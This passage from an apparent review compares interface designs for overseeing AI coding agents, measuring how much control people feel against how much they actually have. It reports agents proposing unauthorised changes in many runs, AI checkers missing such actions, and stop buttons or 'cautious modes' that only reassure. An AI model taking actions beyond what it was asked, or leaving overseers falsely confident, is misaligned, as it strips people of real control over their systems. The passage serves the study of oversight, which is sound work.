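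The agents also proposed no unauthorised changes when the sentence was added, whereas 91 of 384 runs across the three products had ended with such changes under the original requests. The share of tasks Claude Code completed correctly rose from 25% to 94%, so the limits did not make it less useful.

In practice, the gain would probably be smaller. Yang and colleagues took each sentence from the answer key, so it contained exactly the limits that mattered. A developer has to identify those herself, and she may not stick to the limits she writes, like the people in Yan's experiment who approved kinds of action they had earlier ruled out.

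Specific instructions may raise felt control along with real control. In the ghost game that Didion and colleagues used, people had more influence when they chose the direction, and they judged that they had more. However, the evidence for the two effects comes from separate studies, and steering a ghost is far simpler than instructing an agent.

### Showing more, and showing what is missing

Showing more of what an agent is doing sometimes helps. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* reports that greater transparency can improve operators' performance and help them calibrate their trust, based on two studies of interfaces for military robots and unmanned vehicles. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, fuller information about each action also helped people refuse more unsafe requests, though it slowed them down.

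More detail can also make an agent harder to understand. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) draws this conclusion from earlier work on interfaces that show an agent's steps. A log of 90 messages may contain the one line that matters, but the overseer has to find it and know why it matters.

Details alone aren't enough, perhaps partly because a checker also needs to know the limits of the request. Yang and colleagues tested nine AI models as checkers. Showing the models the output of earlier commands as well as the proposed actions raised the share of unauthorised actions they missed from 58% to 62%. When the models also had the sentence stating the request's limits, adding the same outputs reduced misses from 9% to 2%. For example, knowing that a job belongs to a colleague doesn't help a checker that hasn't been told to leave colleagues' jobs alone. People may have a similar problem. In the silent-defect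 experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of the missed defects got through because participants didn't check anything relevant to the requirements.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces show what passed checks establish and highlight requirements that remain untested, but they did not build or test such an interface. In their accounts task, it might show that the tests covered approved charges but no refunds. One participant noticed without help that the supplied example had a similar gap, because it never tested whether the code ignored capital letters.

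The display also needs a source of information other than the agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) includes a study in which 12 people used an interface to decide whether an agent had completed a task correctly. The interface's labels were based on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the interface showed that requirement as met. An agent that overlooks refunds may likewise leave them off its list of untested requirements, and the overseer could then feel surer of faulty work. A list taken from the original requirements, or written by a second system that hasn't seen the agent's reasoning, would be less likely to repeat the mistake.

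### Telling people what they missed

Overseers rarely find out about the faults they miss, so a designer could tell them. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their first results, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, but their average confidence on those tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. Any narrowing of the gap therefore came from participants fixing more defects, not from lower confidence.

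Participants did not check more often in the second round, but their checks got further.

| Step reached | First round (36 attempts) | Second round (35 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

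People improved most at interpreting the evidence. In the first round, they recognised the defect in 11 of the 15 attempts that exposed it, and in the second round, in 19 of 20. Learning that plausible code had been wrong may have made them take an odd result more seriously. But no comparison group did both rounds without seeing results, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

A visible failure also gives people feedback, but any effect on their vigilance may be brief. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues described earlier, participants fixed half of the silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but almost none when a correctly completed task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

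Vigilance fading after a single success may partly explain why people fixed only 9% of the defects, but it can't be the whole explanation. If they had just returned to their usual level of attention, they should have fixed about 39%, as they did before they had seen a visible failure. With so few attempts, chance may have exaggerated the drop. Across all task orders, people did about as well after a visible failure (40%) as before one.

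If vigilance does fade this quickly, one report at the end of a month won't keep an overseer alert. Airport screening software tells screeners immediately when they miss a projected threat. A similar system for agents would need seeded faults, because it can report a miss immediately only if the fault is already known. Seeded faults take up overseers' time, and feedback on easy ones could make people overconfident about harder ones. Feedback on real mistakes avoids those problems but often arrives too late. The developer who approved deleting the billing settings learned of her mistake a week later, by which time she may have approved hundreds of other commands.

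### Controls that only reassure

Some controls make people feel more in control but add little or no real control. A product might have a "cautious mode" that changes only the agent's tone, or a stop button that hides the agent's window while the agent keeps working. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies failures in how people and agents interact, including cases where someone tries to stop or override an agent but doesn't regain control.

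Reassurance is defensible when the person has nothing useful to do. The dial calmed patients with panic disorder without changing the gas they breathed. A harmless setting might also help someone who is nervous about an agent that works better than they do, by persuading them to use it. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use a forecasting model when they had even slight control over it.

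But that control was real, so a designer who wants people to accept an agent can offer a small control that works and describe it accurately.

False reassurance is also more dangerous for an overseer than for a patient with a dial, because she may give up other protections. She may skip a backup because she believes she can stop a deletion halfway, or give the agent her company's card because she believes the cautious mode blocks payments. When something goes wrong, the record will show that she had a control and did not use it.

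A working control can stop working without anyone intending it, as the Gemini CLI user with 14 rules against deleting branches discovered. Designers could reduce this risk by testing controls automatically and displaying the results. For example, an interface could show, next to the stop button, when the button last halted a test run. The results would give overseers a reason to feel in control and warn them when a control has stopped working.

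### How the designs compare

The last column of the table shows whether any of the studies discussed here measured both felt and real control in the same people. Ratings of trust or confidence don't count as measures of felt control.

| Design | Felt control | Real control | Main cost | Both measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only for risky actions | Not measured | Not measured; limited by how much harm falls in the risky tier | Harm outside the tier goes unseen | No |
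| Automatic classifier or reviewer | Still rated highly in Yan's experiment | Less harm overall from obvious dangers, but the overseer's own share can shrink | Poor decisions when permission is unclear | Yes, in Yan's experiment, with one question on felt control |
| Rules set in advance | Still rated highly in Yan's experiment | People blocked fewer unrequested actions than those who answered every prompt | People may not follow their own rules | Yes, in Yan's experiment, with one question on felt control |
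| Approving or editing a plan | Not measured | No reliable overall gain; edits spoiled some good plans | Higher workload | No |
| Cognitive forcing | Not measured | Less acceptance of wrong advice | Time, and people dislike it | No |
| Specific instructions | Higher in a simple game | No unauthorised actions when the stated limits were complete | Someone has to know and state the limits | No |
| Fuller information about each action | Not measured | Fewer unsafe approvals | Decisions take more than twice as long | No |
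| Display of what remains untested | Not measured | Not measured | A list from the agent may repeat its mistakes | No |
| Feedback on missed faults | Not measured; confidence barely changed | More defects fixed, perhaps partly through practice | Needs known faults and may have to be repeated | No |
| Controls that only reassure | Slightly higher among people who used a placebo slider | None, by design | People may give up other protection | Only felt control; real control is zero by design |
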